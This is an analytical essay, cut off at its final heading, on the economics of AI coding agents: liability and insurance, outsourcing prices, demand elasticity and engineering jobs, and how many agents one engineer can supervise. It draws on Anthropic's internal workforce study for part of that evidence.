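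Under the directive, an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the developer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if, for example, the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. When a case is too complex for the claimant to prove in full, a court may accept that a defect was likely. Liability normally lasts ten years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. The product counts as under the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can still send updates.

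Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. It excludes property used only for work, and a purely financial loss doesn't create liability by itself. A patient might have a claim if a fault in the clinic's reminders led them to miss treatment and suffer harm, but they would need to rely on other law if the fault only caused a second bill. The shop couldn't use the directive to recover its $100,000 either, and would depend on its contract with the seller or on national rules about fault, which the directive leaves in place.

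Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A company whose AI agent adds open-source code to a product therefore has reason to check that code. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer.

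These rules don't require a company to employ experienced engineers. Because liability doesn't depend on fault, a careful review won't excuse a company whose product injures someone. The law gives companies a reason to pay for fewer defects, but experienced engineers benefit only if employing them is the cheapest way to prevent those defects.

Insurance can weaken that reason. Large clients often require their suppliers to have professional indemnity insurance, which usually covers claims over faulty work up to a limit, after the seller pays a first part called the excess. A seller with 200 projects a year, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim, can expect two claims a year. An experienced reviewer who halves the number of faults prevents $100,000 of losses a year, but if the excess is $20,000 per claim, the seller saves only $20,000 unless the insurer also lowers the premium. The seller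 has a much better reason to hire the reviewer if the premium depends on the quality of checking.

Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to compete increasingly on their ability to guarantee results. Experts would then gather in a few firms with enough capital to cover large losses. They base this prediction on their theory, and no insurance policy terms or premiums support it yet.

### What clients have paid since agents arrived

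India's outsourcing industry offers some of the clearest evidence on prices because it sells engineers' work on a huge scale. According to a December report by the bank Nomura, summarised in webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026), clients now save 25% to 40% because of AI, compared with the 15% to 25% discounts they typically got before at contract renewal. The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian company, told Ishwarbharath and colleagues that clients were demanding the same work for 25% to 30% less.

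*AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that some clients are reopening contracts before they end. Smaller projects are also getting scarcer, which Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) attributes to both AI and weak spending on optional work. Nomura expects the pressure to ease within two or three quarters because much of the business has already had one round of price cuts.

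A lower price for a job doesn't have to mean lower hourly pay. The table shows a hypothetical freelancer who charges $120 an hour for the 8-hour task used to compare agents with engineers. Using an agent adds $40 for tokens, which the freelancer either pays or passes on to the buyer.

| Contract | Hours worked | Client pays | Seller earns per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, no agent | 8 | $960 | $120 |
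| Hourly, with an agent | 3.1 | $412 | $120 |
| Fixed price, with an agent | 3.1 | $960 | $297 |
| Fixed price less 30%, with an agent | 3.1 | $672 | $204 |
| Fixed price less 30%, agent saves only 18% of the time | 6.6 | $672 | $96 |

On an hourly contract, the client gets the whole saving from AI and the freelancer has to find more work. On a fixed price, the freelancer keeps the saving until the client asks for a discount. If the discount is larger than the real saving, the freelancer is worse off. Outsourcing companies run the same risk. Tech Mahindra's chief executive said some rivals were pricing in productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years. A contract that shares the savings limits this risk. Cognizant and Daimler Truck split the savings from AI in one deal, according to people familiar with it.

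The discounts apply to whole teams, so we can't tell from them how the price of the most experienced people changed. Clients may still want those people. Phil Fersht of the research firm HFS Research said that smaller companies were winning business by assigning senior leaders quickly and offering flexible prices. In April to June 2026, revenue rose by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, another mid-sized company, but by only 1% to 3% at four of the largest. Lower prices or better salesmanship could explain much of that difference.

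Clients may be able to get a discount from freelancers without using AI. One of Hasan's interviewees, who works in marketing, said that clients offered less because they could do the job with AI themselves. Only three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly, and none of them was among the nine developers. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that clients underpay freelancers for checking code because they regard it as easier than writing code, though finding a fault in code that looks right can take more experience than writing it. According to the paper, clients have treated the correction of machine translations the same way. If this is common, skill at checking code could be scarce without being well paid.

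Marketplace data look better for people who sell complex work. Upwork (2026), a large freelance marketplace, reported that spending per contract rose 9% in the third quarter from a year earlier, and the number of contracts worth at least $100,000 rose 7%. Spending on freelancers with AI skills grew 55% to $112 million, about an eighth of all spending on the site. Upwork has also launched a service that lets an AI agent find a human expert who can start immediately.

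But these numbers measure spending, not hourly rates. Average spending rises if clients with small jobs leave, even if nobody pays a higher rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) used figures published by October and found that Upwork's number of active clients had fallen by 4.1% in a year and its total volume by 3.6%. At Fiverr, a rival known for smaller jobs, the number of active buyers fell by 21.9% while spending per buyer rose. Both sites sell many services besides software.

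### What could replace a personal reputation

An agent vendor may be able to offer a better guarantee than any individual. It takes about 5,500 tasks without a serious fault to show with 95% confidence that such faults occur in fewer than 0.055% of tasks. An engineer who finished one task every working day would need about 22 years to build that record, while a vendor with thousands of customers might do it in a day. The vendor could then estimate its losses, add them to the price and promise to pay for any fault. If it did, the shop wouldn't need to know whether a careful person had looked at the code.

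This would remove much of the premium for experienced people on ordinary work, but large losses are harder to cover. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so one weakness can cause faults for all of them at once. If 10,000 customers each lost $100,000, the vendor would owe $1 billion. A vendor would probably cap how much it promises to cover, so buyers who could lose more than the cap would still pay for extra checking. The vendor would also want some experienced people to keep claims down, though perhaps far fewer than its customers used to employ.

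Automated tests and cheap repeated attempts could replace another part of what buyers pay experienced people extra for. Malo and colleagues report that the lowest cost of solving at least 60% of a set of coding exercises fell from $186.50 to $4.80 between December 2024 and August 2025. At that price, a buyer can let an agent keep trying until its work passes every test.

However, repeated attempts can't remove the faults that the tests miss. Suppose 70% of attempts are sound, and the tests pass all of these but also 10% of the faulty ones. About 4.1% of the accepted work is then faulty, however many attempts the agent needs. If the tests pass only 1% of faulty attempts, the figure falls to about 0.4%. When a fault costs $1 million, an expert who finds half of the remaining faults is worth about $20,500 per accepted piece of work with the weaker tests, but only about $2,100 with the better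 ones. Better tests can therefore remove most of the premium for experience, even when faults are expensive.

Someone has to know what to test. Malo and colleagues cite a case in which a physicist supervising an agent found an invalid calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. They also describe the Craft suite, 12 open-source programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. Developers using agents produced the suite in 12 days, with almost 31,000 test functions, but the programs' median rating in the project's own plans was 50% ready for real work.

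Many buyers don't need work of the highest quality. A department that wants a tool for recording and trimming screen videos may lose $500 if the tool fails. Cutting the risk of failure from 5% to 1% is worth $20, the cost of ten minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build what it needed.

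So far, there is little sign that such decisions have reduced software purchases overall. Only 18.6% of the developers who described their in-house software in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey said they were replacing paid vendors. In the United States, packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But those investment figures end before the much stronger agents of 2026. They are also based on what firms pay their developers to build in-house software, so they wouldn't rise if a company's existing staff built more for the same pay.

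## Estimating whether cheaper software means more or fewer engineers

The case for lasting engineering jobs depends on buyers ordering much more software once agents make it cheaper. People often call this the Jevons argument, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, recounts his claim that more efficient steam engines made energy from coal cheaper and therefore more widely used. In software, engineers' hours correspond to the coal, so total hours may rise even though each program needs fewer.

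*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay on coding agents, contrasts software with farming. People can eat only so much, so machines that made food cheaper to produce cut the number of farm workers. By contrast, the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and the number of programmers in the United States has risen from almost none around 1950 to millions. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) uses Jevons's argument to explain why cheaper development makes more uses of software worth paying for, but leaves open whether demand will grow faster than costs fall.

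### The rule when engineers are the whole cost

Cheaper software keeps every engineer employed only if orders grow as fast as output per engineer. Suppose engineers' pay is the only cost of software, each engineer comes to produce A times as much, and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers. The price falls to 1/A of its old level. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, buyers order A^ε times as much software, and each piece takes 1/A of the labour. So

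new employment ÷ old employment = A^ε × 1/A = A^(ε−1)

If engineers become three times as productive, a group of 100 shrinks to 58 when ε is 0.5, stays at 100 when ε is 1 and grows to 173 when ε is 1.5. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, also derives that productivity growth reduces employment when the elasticity is below one and increases it when the elasticity is above one.

The better the agents, the larger the rise or fall in jobs. With a tenfold gain, the 100 engineers become 32 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 316 at 1.5. Two people who agree on how good agents will be can therefore make opposite forecasts about jobs if they assume different elasticities.

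### When engineers are only part of the cost

Companies that make software also pay for computers, offices, sales and management. Suppose engineers account for $60 of every $100 of cost. If they become three times as productive, the $60 falls to $20 while the other $40 stays the same, so the price falls only to $60. Each piece still needs just a third of the labour, so

new employment ÷ old employment = (1 ÷ 0.6)^ε ÷ 3

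Employment grows only if this is above one, which requires an elasticity of more than ln 3 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 2.15.

| Price elasticity | Jobs left of 100 if engineers are the whole cost | Jobs left of 100 if engineers are 60% of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 | 43 |
| 1 | 100 | 56 |
| 1.5 | 173 | 72 |
| 2 | 300 | 93 |
| 2.5 | 520 | 120 |

The elasticity needed to keep all the jobs also rises as agents improve. It is about 1.9 if engineers become twice as productive, 2.15 if three times and almost 3 if ten times. The price can't fall below the $40 of other costs, so orders eventually stop growing, while the labour in each piece keeps shrinking. With any fixed elasticity, good enough agents would therefore reduce the number of jobs.

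The other costs may fall too. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models development as combining labour with existing software, so better and more varied software makes new programs cheaper to write. If the other $40 halved, the price would fall to $40 and employment would grow at any elasticity above 1.2. If it stayed at $40, tokens costing 4% of what the engineers used to cost would add about $2.50 to the price and raise the break-even elasticity to 2.3.

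### What the calculation assumes

This result depends heavily on the assumption that buyers receive the whole saving. If sellers kept half of it, the price in the example would fall only to $80, and employment would grow only if the elasticity were above 4.9. Clients of Indian outsourcing companies, who Nomura says now save 25% to 40%, seem to be getting much of the benefit. A 40% discount matches full pass-through in the example, while a 25% discount would put the break-even elasticity at 3.8. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) finds that about 40% of American coders work in the industry that includes contract software development, where clients can bargain in the same way. A company that employs its own engineers is both buyer and seller, so it gets the saving immediately.

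The formula also holds wages constant. If companies want more engineers than they can find, pay rises and software prices fall less, so part of the gain goes into higher pay instead of new jobs. The formula probably underestimates engineering jobs because it holds quality constant too. Agents may help companies make better products, which buyers may want more of even at the old price.

Crane and Soto think buyers are more likely to respond strongly in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. Engineers could lose jobs for several years even if demand eventually grows enough to bring those jobs back.

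The size of the productivity gain is uncertain and depends on what one counts as output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. They matched each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%.

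Buyers pay for working software, so the release figure may be closest to the gain that matters for jobs. If the gain is 30% instead of 200%, and engineers make up 60% of cost, an elasticity of 0.5 would leave 83 of 100 jobs instead of 43. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort in those steps, so even unlimited code would raise final output only by a limited amount. But the study dates from May 2026, and better agents may be able to do more of those steps.

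### How strongly buyers respond to lower prices

Economists haven't settled the price elasticity of demand for software. *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) has the most encouraging figures for engineers. Output per developer in the United States, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so companies needed more developers. Bessen calls the recent figures only suggestive because they cover so few years.

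These growth rates allow a rough estimate of the elasticity. If engineers are 60% of cost and nothing else changes, a 6% gain in output per developer lowers the price by about 3.4%. If lower prices explained all of the 9.3% growth in output, the elasticity would be about 2.6. But demand for software also rises as the economy grows, even when prices stay the same. If 3 percentage points of the growth would have happened anyway, the elasticity would be about 1.7. If productivity tripled, a workforce of 100 engineers would grow to 124 under the first estimate and shrink to 80 under the second. The available data aren't enough to determine which estimate is closer.

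Bessen argues that a further 50% gain in productivity should add jobs, because output per developer has risen 150% since 2003 and jobs grew throughout. That is a good reason to doubt predictions of immediate mass unemployment. It is less reassuring if agents achieve in two or three years what took earlier tools two decades, because buyers would have much less time to find new uses for software.

The evidence from app stores is less favourable. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading mostly free programs. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores and slightly on Google Play, but has changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share didn't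 attract even a modest number of users. Many of the new applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data also leave out programs that companies use internally, which may be where most of the unmet demand is.

Hiring at individual companies can be a misleading guide to the whole market. A company that cuts its prices may win customers from its rivals and hire more engineers, even if customers overall buy little more software. Raymond and Dillon therefore warn that AI's effect on employment could be more negative across the market than at the firms they studied.

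### Why automation first added jobs and later cut them

Other industries show that the elasticity can change. During the nineteenth century, American cotton workers became almost 30 times as productive, but people bought 100 times as much cotton cloth, so employment grew. In the second half of the twentieth century, productivity kept rising but employment fell. Mills weaving cotton and man-made fibres employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Trade explains some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s. Bessen found the same rise and fall in employment in steel and cars, and estimated the price elasticity near the beginning and end of each industry's record.

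| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation is that people have many uses for a product and value some far more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. When the price is high, most uses aren't worth the cost, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once cloth is so cheap that people have nearly all they want, another cut leads to very few.

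The same thing could happen with software. Suppose a company has ideas for 100 internal tools, with values spread evenly between zero and $10,000. Each takes an engineer 75 hours at $120 an hour, or $9,000, so only ten are worth building. The table shows what happens if engineers' productivity triples repeatedly and their pay is the only cost.

| Output per engineer | Cost of one tool | Tools worth building | Engineer hours needed |
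|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | $9,000 | 10 | 750 |
| 3 times | $3,000 | 70 | 1,750 |
| 9 times | $1,000 | 90 | 750 |
| 27 times | $333 | 97 | 270 |

The first improvement more than doubles the amount of work for engineers. The second returns it to its original level, and the third cuts it by almost two thirds. An economist who measured the elasticity during the first improvement would have predicted the effects of the later ones badly.

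Nobody knows how far along this path software is. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* argues that any limit on demand is far off, because almost all mental work benefits from software and people are already making small one-off programs that nobody would have paid for before. The example fixes the number of uses at 100, but new products can add more. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, found that computer use was associated with job losses in American manufacturing between 1984 and 2007 but with a weak rise in employment elsewhere. That suggests demand outside manufacturing still had room to grow.

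Software could reach its turning point sooner than cotton, which took more than a century. In Bessen's model the turning point depends on how low the price gets relative to incomes, and agents could lower the price of software quickly. Bessen limited his 2019 conclusions to the next ten or twenty years because markets might fill up by then, and because AI might completely replace people in many occupations, in which case more demand for the product would no longer create jobs. When he wrote, AI still failed badly at many of the tasks people did, so he expected it to automate only parts of most jobs.

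His elasticities are very rough, as he says. They also come from three industries whose employment had already fallen, so they can't show how common this pattern is among all products.

### Customers who build their own software

Agents also let customers make programs they would once have bought. Malo and colleagues compare the full costs of buying and building over several years. Buying includes subscriptions, setup, administration and the cost of being tied to one supplier. Building includes writing the program, checking it, moving staff over, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. The illustrative comparison below is for a department of 20 people that needs a screen recorder for three years, and it ignores the cost of being tied to a supplier.

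| Part of the cost | Buying | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions at $15 per person a month | $10,800 | |
| Setting up and administration | $1,000 | |
| Five supervised agent tasks at $412 each | | $2,060 |
| Checking the tool and moving staff over, 12 hours | | $1,440 |
| Hosting at $30 a month | | $1,080 |
| Maintenance, one hour a month | | $4,320 |
| One $500 failure a year | | $1,500 |
| Total | $11,800 | $10,400 |

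Building is slightly cheaper, but a second hour of maintenance a month would raise its cost to $14,720. Writing the program accounts for only a fifth of the total cost, so even if an agent wrote it for free, the saving wouldn't cover the extra hour.

When customers build their own software, the total amount of work may go up, because they repeat much of what a vendor does once for everybody. The tool in the example needs about 21 hours of skilled work a year, so 80 such tools would fill one full-time job of 1,700 hours. The vendor would lose $288,000 a year in subscriptions from those 80 customers. If it spends a quarter of its income on engineers, that money paid for about a third of one engineer.

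Whether this work creates engineering jobs depends on who does it. A job is an engineering job, whatever its title, if the company hires someone for their ability to judge and maintain software. An accountant who spends three hours a week improving a script still earns an accountant's pay, and employment statistics still count them as an accountant. If productivity triples, the price elasticity of demand for software is 1.5 and engineers are the only cost, there will be enough work for 173 engineers where there was once enough for 100. But if people in other occupations do more than 42% of that work, fewer than 100 engineering jobs will remain.

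The essay on software engineers argues that this is unlikely, because people had similar hopes for earlier languages such as COBOL and SQL, which were supposed to let non-specialists write programs, and the real barrier was judgement, not syntax. It concedes that the distinction between engineers and other people who get computers to do new things may turn out to be only in name. Anthropic's usage data are evidence against the essay's view, because people in other occupations succeeded with its agent almost as often as software workers did. But those data cover single sessions, and an accountant who can build a tool may still need an engineer to keep it secure and working two years later.

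Malo and colleagues describe how this kind of work followed at Lucid, a software company. Its product team compared commercial products, then built its own tool, Archie, for researching customer accounts. The company also mentions code review, security work, usage costs and doubts about maintenance. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 77% of the developers who described their in-house software wrote small scripts and 63% built internal tools for their teams. The respondents were developers, so the survey doesn't measure how much accountants, lawyers and others are building.

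### New work that agents create

AI systems can find security flaws faster than people repair them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covers the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed as fixed and another 4,866 listed as reported to the software's maintainers.

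Clearing the backlog would employ few people. If each of the 4,866 repairs took eight hours, the work would keep about 23 engineers busy for a year. If agents cut that to three hours each, it would take about nine engineers. The total work is certainly greater, since this is one company's list and organisations that use the affected programs have to test and install each repair. But a backlog supports lasting jobs only if new flaws keep arriving as fast as engineers fix the old ones. Somebody also has to pay for the repairs, and volunteers maintain many open-source programs.

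Maintenance could be a steadier source of work, because every new program adds code that someone has to maintain. Malo and colleagues cite research in which an early gain in development speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity. In SWE-chat, a collection of recorded agent sessions cited in the essay on software engineers, code written with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The developers volunteered, so the rate may not be typical.

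It's easy to count some of this work twice. The time an engineer spends checking an agent's code for a new program is part of the labour needed to produce that program, so a good estimate of the productivity gain already includes it. Only tasks outside the production of new software, such as repairing flaws in code written ten years ago, add to the total.

The strongest objection is that agents may do the new work too. With a threefold productivity gain, a demand elasticity of 0.5 and engineers' pay as the only cost, 58 of 100 jobs remain, so new tasks have to supply the other 42. If agents also make engineers three times as productive at the new tasks, filling those 42 jobs takes as much new work as 127 engineers would have done without agents. Agents already carry out most routine fixes, so it would be unwise to assume that the new tasks will stay with people. The essay on software engineers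 replies that when agents take over one kind of decision, companies start competing on harder ones, and that this process has no limit. Even if that is right, employment would hold up only if the harder decisions occupied as many engineers as the easier ones did.

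## How many agents one engineer can supervise

The number of engineers a company needs depends on how much of their attention each task takes. An engineer's span of control is the number of agents (or people) the engineer can direct at once. If each hour of an agent's work needs *a* minutes of attention,

span of control ≤ 60 ÷ *a*

Ten minutes of attention per hour allow six agents, and five minutes allow twelve.

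Switching between agents lowers these numbers, because an engineer who returns to an agent after a quarter of an hour has to remember what it was doing. If the ten minutes are split into four check-ins, and each adds two minutes of remembering, each agent takes 18 minutes of the engineer's time every hour, and the engineer can direct only three. If each agent saved its questions for a single check-in, it would take 12 minutes, and the engineer could direct five. Meetings lower the numbers further by leaving less time for agents.

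The number of agents an engineer supervises is a poor measure of how much work gets done. The task in the earlier cost comparison took 1.5 hours of supervision, so an engineer can direct two agents at once if each takes three hours to do it, but only one if a faster model takes an hour and a half. In both cases the engineer gets through 5.3 tasks in an eight-hour day, or 2.6 after allowing for time spent redoing rejected work. Managers should therefore count finished tasks per engineer before they count agents.

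### A minimum of human judgement

Better agents need less help, but some decisions may still take a person's time. Suppose 70 of the 90 minutes of supervision are routine, such as explaining how the code works and correcting small mistakes. The other 20 go to decisions the company wants a person to make, such as what the customer really needs and whether to release the change. The table leaves out rejected work.

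| Routine supervision per task (minutes) | Human judgement per task (minutes) | Tasks per eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 5.3 |
| 35 | 20 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 20 | 17.8 |
| 0 | 20 | 24 |

Even if agents needed no routine help, an engineer could handle at most 24 tasks a day. Each task would still take some of an engineer's time, so some jobs would remain as long as people order software. But the same task used to take a full day, so orders would have to rise 24-fold to keep the present number of engineers busy.

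Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, turns this idea into a model of managers and their teams. Each team member takes up a share *c* of the manager's time:

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) ÷ (1 + *γK*)

Here *c*₀ is the share before the firm adopts AI, *K* is the amount of AI that helps with coordination, *γ* is how effective that AI is, and *f* is the floor, the part that AI can't reduce. The largest possible span is 1 ÷ *c*, which is the 60 ÷ *a* rule with time measured in hours. As AI improves, the span approaches 1 ÷ *f*. The next table applies the formula to an engineer who starts by giving each agent ten minutes an hour.

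| Improvement in AI (*γK*) | Span with a floor of two minutes | Span with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 |
| 9 | 21 | 60 |
| Without limit | 30 | Unlimited |

The two columns are close early on, so a company couldn't easily tell from its first year with agents whether it faced a floor. Much later, the floor makes them differ widely.

Farach's floor consists of decisions at "forks", points where work could go in clearly different directions and nobody can easily try the alternatives first. An editor deciding whether to publish a contested story faces a fork. In software, agents can build two versions of a web page for the engineer to compare, so that choice needs little judgement in advance. A clinic can't undo the deletion of old patient records, so that decision needs careful judgement first. Making alternatives easier to try can therefore lower the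 floor, and an engineer who makes changes easy to reverse can safely direct more agents.

The size of the floor is an assumption. Farach cites a 2026 benchmark in which AI models made the right choice at 62.3% of forks when the deciding evidence was already available, but at only 21.0% when it would appear after much more work. This suggests some forks are hard for AI, but Farach notes that it doesn't measure how much of a supervisor's time they need. The model also describes managers of people, and Farach says that applying it to someone who supervises agents would need a separate test. It also requires the floor to grow with the number of workers. A fixed-length weekly planning meeting takes up time but doesn't limit the span, because the manager could still add workers who needed almost no attention.

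There is some evidence that AI increases the number of people each manager supervises in ordinary companies. Farach cites a study of more than 3,100 US public companies that cut layers of management after adopting AI. The study concerns AI in general, though, and a company may cut managers without making the remaining ones better at supervising.

### Why the span can narrow first

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) models workers who solve routine problems and pass the hard ones to experts. AI can do some of the work, but people have to spend time checking it because its mistakes look like correct answers to anyone who doesn't know the subject. In this model, as AI improves, the span (the number of workers per expert) first narrows and later widens.

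When AI does the workers' tasks, the firm soon needs fewer workers, but those who remain still bring most of the hard problems to the experts. Suppose a firm has 12 workers and two experts, a span of six workers per expert. With AI, the firm needs only eight workers, but the experts are as busy as before, so the span drops to four. The firm then starts hiring workers who know more, so they can check the AI's output themselves and ask for help less often. Once one expert can answer all the questions from eight such workers, the span rises to eight.

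AI can also assist workers instead of taking over their tasks, or it can help the experts. Either way, the firm at first hires people who know less, because they can now get by with help from AI or from experts who have more time. These workers bring the experts more problems, so each expert can supervise fewer of them. Later, AI saves so much expert time that each expert can supervise more workers again.

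These spans count people, but something similar can happen with agents if engineers respond to a better model by giving it harder work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's employees do this as soon as a new model arrives. For example, an engineer's agents might each need ten minutes of supervision an hour. A new model needs only five on the same work, but the engineer moves half the agents to harder problems that need 20. The average is now 12.5 minutes, so the number of agents the engineer can supervise falls from six to just under five, even though the new model is better at everything.

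Together, the two models suggest that the number of agents one engineer can supervise will fall for a while, then rise towards a limit. Xu and colleagues warn firms against removing layers of staff in the early stage, because firms may lose their experts just when more work needs checking. Neither model shows when the number will start to rise. A company can look for the change by using its own records to track whether experienced engineers are spending more or less time on each finished task.

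### What Anthropic found among its own staff

The most detailed evidence on supervision comes from the study of Anthropic's workforce that Wilmers and colleagues published on 16 October 2026. According to a Chinese-language account, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, they used employment records, AI-use logs, output measures, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and 17 long interviews.

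In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more hours in total than its employees for the first time. By August, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), this ratio comes from adding up the running time of all interactive sessions, leaving out any wait of more than 30 minutes, and assuming that employees work 40 hours a week.

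Six agent-hours per employee-hour leave at most ten minutes of attention for each agent-hour, even if employees do nothing but supervise. But they also do a lot of other work, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown. The ratio counts running time rather than output, so three agents that run for an hour count as three hours whether or not their work is any good. Running time also seems to include shorter waits, which would inflate the ratio.

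Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for people to respond, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. The span rule shows how opening too many sessions could cause this. If an engineer opens 30 sessions that each need ten minutes of attention per hour of work, only six can run at any moment, and the average agent waits 80% of the time. But agents also wait while their users are at lunch, so the 80% figure doesn't prove that employees had too many agents.

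Agents can spend much of their time waiting even when no person is holding them up. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed agents that built 11 features of a phone app overnight, one after another, with another agent as their manager. The model was working for 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest included tests, builds of the app, checks in a simulated phone and idle time. A few changes to the process doubled the number of features in the next run.

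Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software failures, points out that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent uses no tokens, though if its cache expires, rereading an 80,000-token conversation costs $0.64 on Claude Fable 5.2. An interruption that takes two minutes of the engineer's time costs $4 at $120 an hour. Unless a customer is waiting for the result, it is usually better to let the agent wait until the engineer reaches a natural break.

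Agents make this harder because they don't communicate urgency well. One engineer in the study compared them to children who use the same tone to ask for help with a juice box and with a bleeding finger. A supervising engineer therefore has to switch attention to every request to find out which ones matter.

#### More output than anyone can read

The study also estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports 12 hours for marketing and communications, 26 for legal and policy, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of their agents' output. Engineers therefore have to choose what to read, and a bad choice can let a fault through. Leaving text unread isn't necessarily neglect, because agents produce plenty that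 nobody needs to read, such as notes and abandoned drafts.

Employees have responded by doing more meta-work, which means managing their agents. It makes up 29% of interactive sessions on infrastructure teams, the highest share of any team. Employees write specifications for groups of agents and have one agent review another's output. One engineer uses an agent to sort requests from the other agents. In April, an open survey question asked how AI had changed people's daily work, and 20% of answers described a shift from doing work to managing Claude.

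Such systems raise the number of agents a person can direct, but they may not lower the minimum human judgement the work needs. In Blahunka's setup, the managing agent approved each plan and merged each feature after two AI reviewers from different companies had checked it. If Blahunka then spent 20 minutes on each feature deciding whether it was what the app needed, the night's work would still take three hours and 40 minutes to review. Skipping that step means trusting the AI reviewers not to miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

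#### Whether the extra output was real

Company growth or easier projects could explain part of the fivefold rise in engineers' commits. To isolate the effect of agents, the study compared 192 engineers who adopted a coding agent with 74 who hadn't yet. It measured how each engineer's output changed over time and subtracted changes shared by all engineers in the same month. Commits rose quickly after adoption, and the increase was statistically significant.

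The study also compared the quality of code that an agent wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the program. According to the Chinese account, it found no statistically significant difference in the share deleted or reversed within 90 days. This is better evidence than a count of commits, and it makes the worst fears about agents' code less likely to be true. But it covers only faults that somebody noticed within those 90 days, and engineers may notice fewer faults in agents' code if they read less of it.

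The study cautions that "more code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact" and that engineers didn't adopt the tools at random. The first to adopt an agent may have been those whose work suited it best.

#### Fewer juniors and more judgement

Juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. Job advertisements for juniors fell especially sharply after December 2025. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

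These shares show that most of the growth in Anthropic's technical hiring went to experienced people, but they don't show how many juniors were hired. Anthropic tripled in size within a year. If its technical hires had risen from 100 to 300, a 9% junior share would still have meant 27 juniors, as many as before.

Limited attention could explain part of this. If each hour of agent work takes ten minutes to direct, an experienced engineer who spends an hour a day helping a junior could instead use that hour to direct six hours of agent work. The junior will eventually need less help, but may be working for another employer by then.

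Wilmers and colleagues also studied what hiring managers look for, using software to classify scorecards from the interviews of several thousand employees since 2024. Scorecards for technical roles came to emphasise autonomy and judgement more than before, and knowledge of a particular field less. The share of technical assessments that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15%. One employee said that a jump in what AI could do for performance engineers, who make programs run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". Supervisors of agents need autonomy and judgement, since someone who directs six agents has little time to ask a colleague what to do.

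Anthropic makes the agents, so it has a strong reason to present them well, and outsiders can't examine the data behind its account. Its staff also have newer models and bigger AI budgets than most engineers, and employees described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Its results help show what happens when a company uses agents as much as it can, but they are a poor guide to how quickly a bank or a hospital will reach that level of use, or whether it should try.

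### Backlogs, tired supervisors and unread approvals

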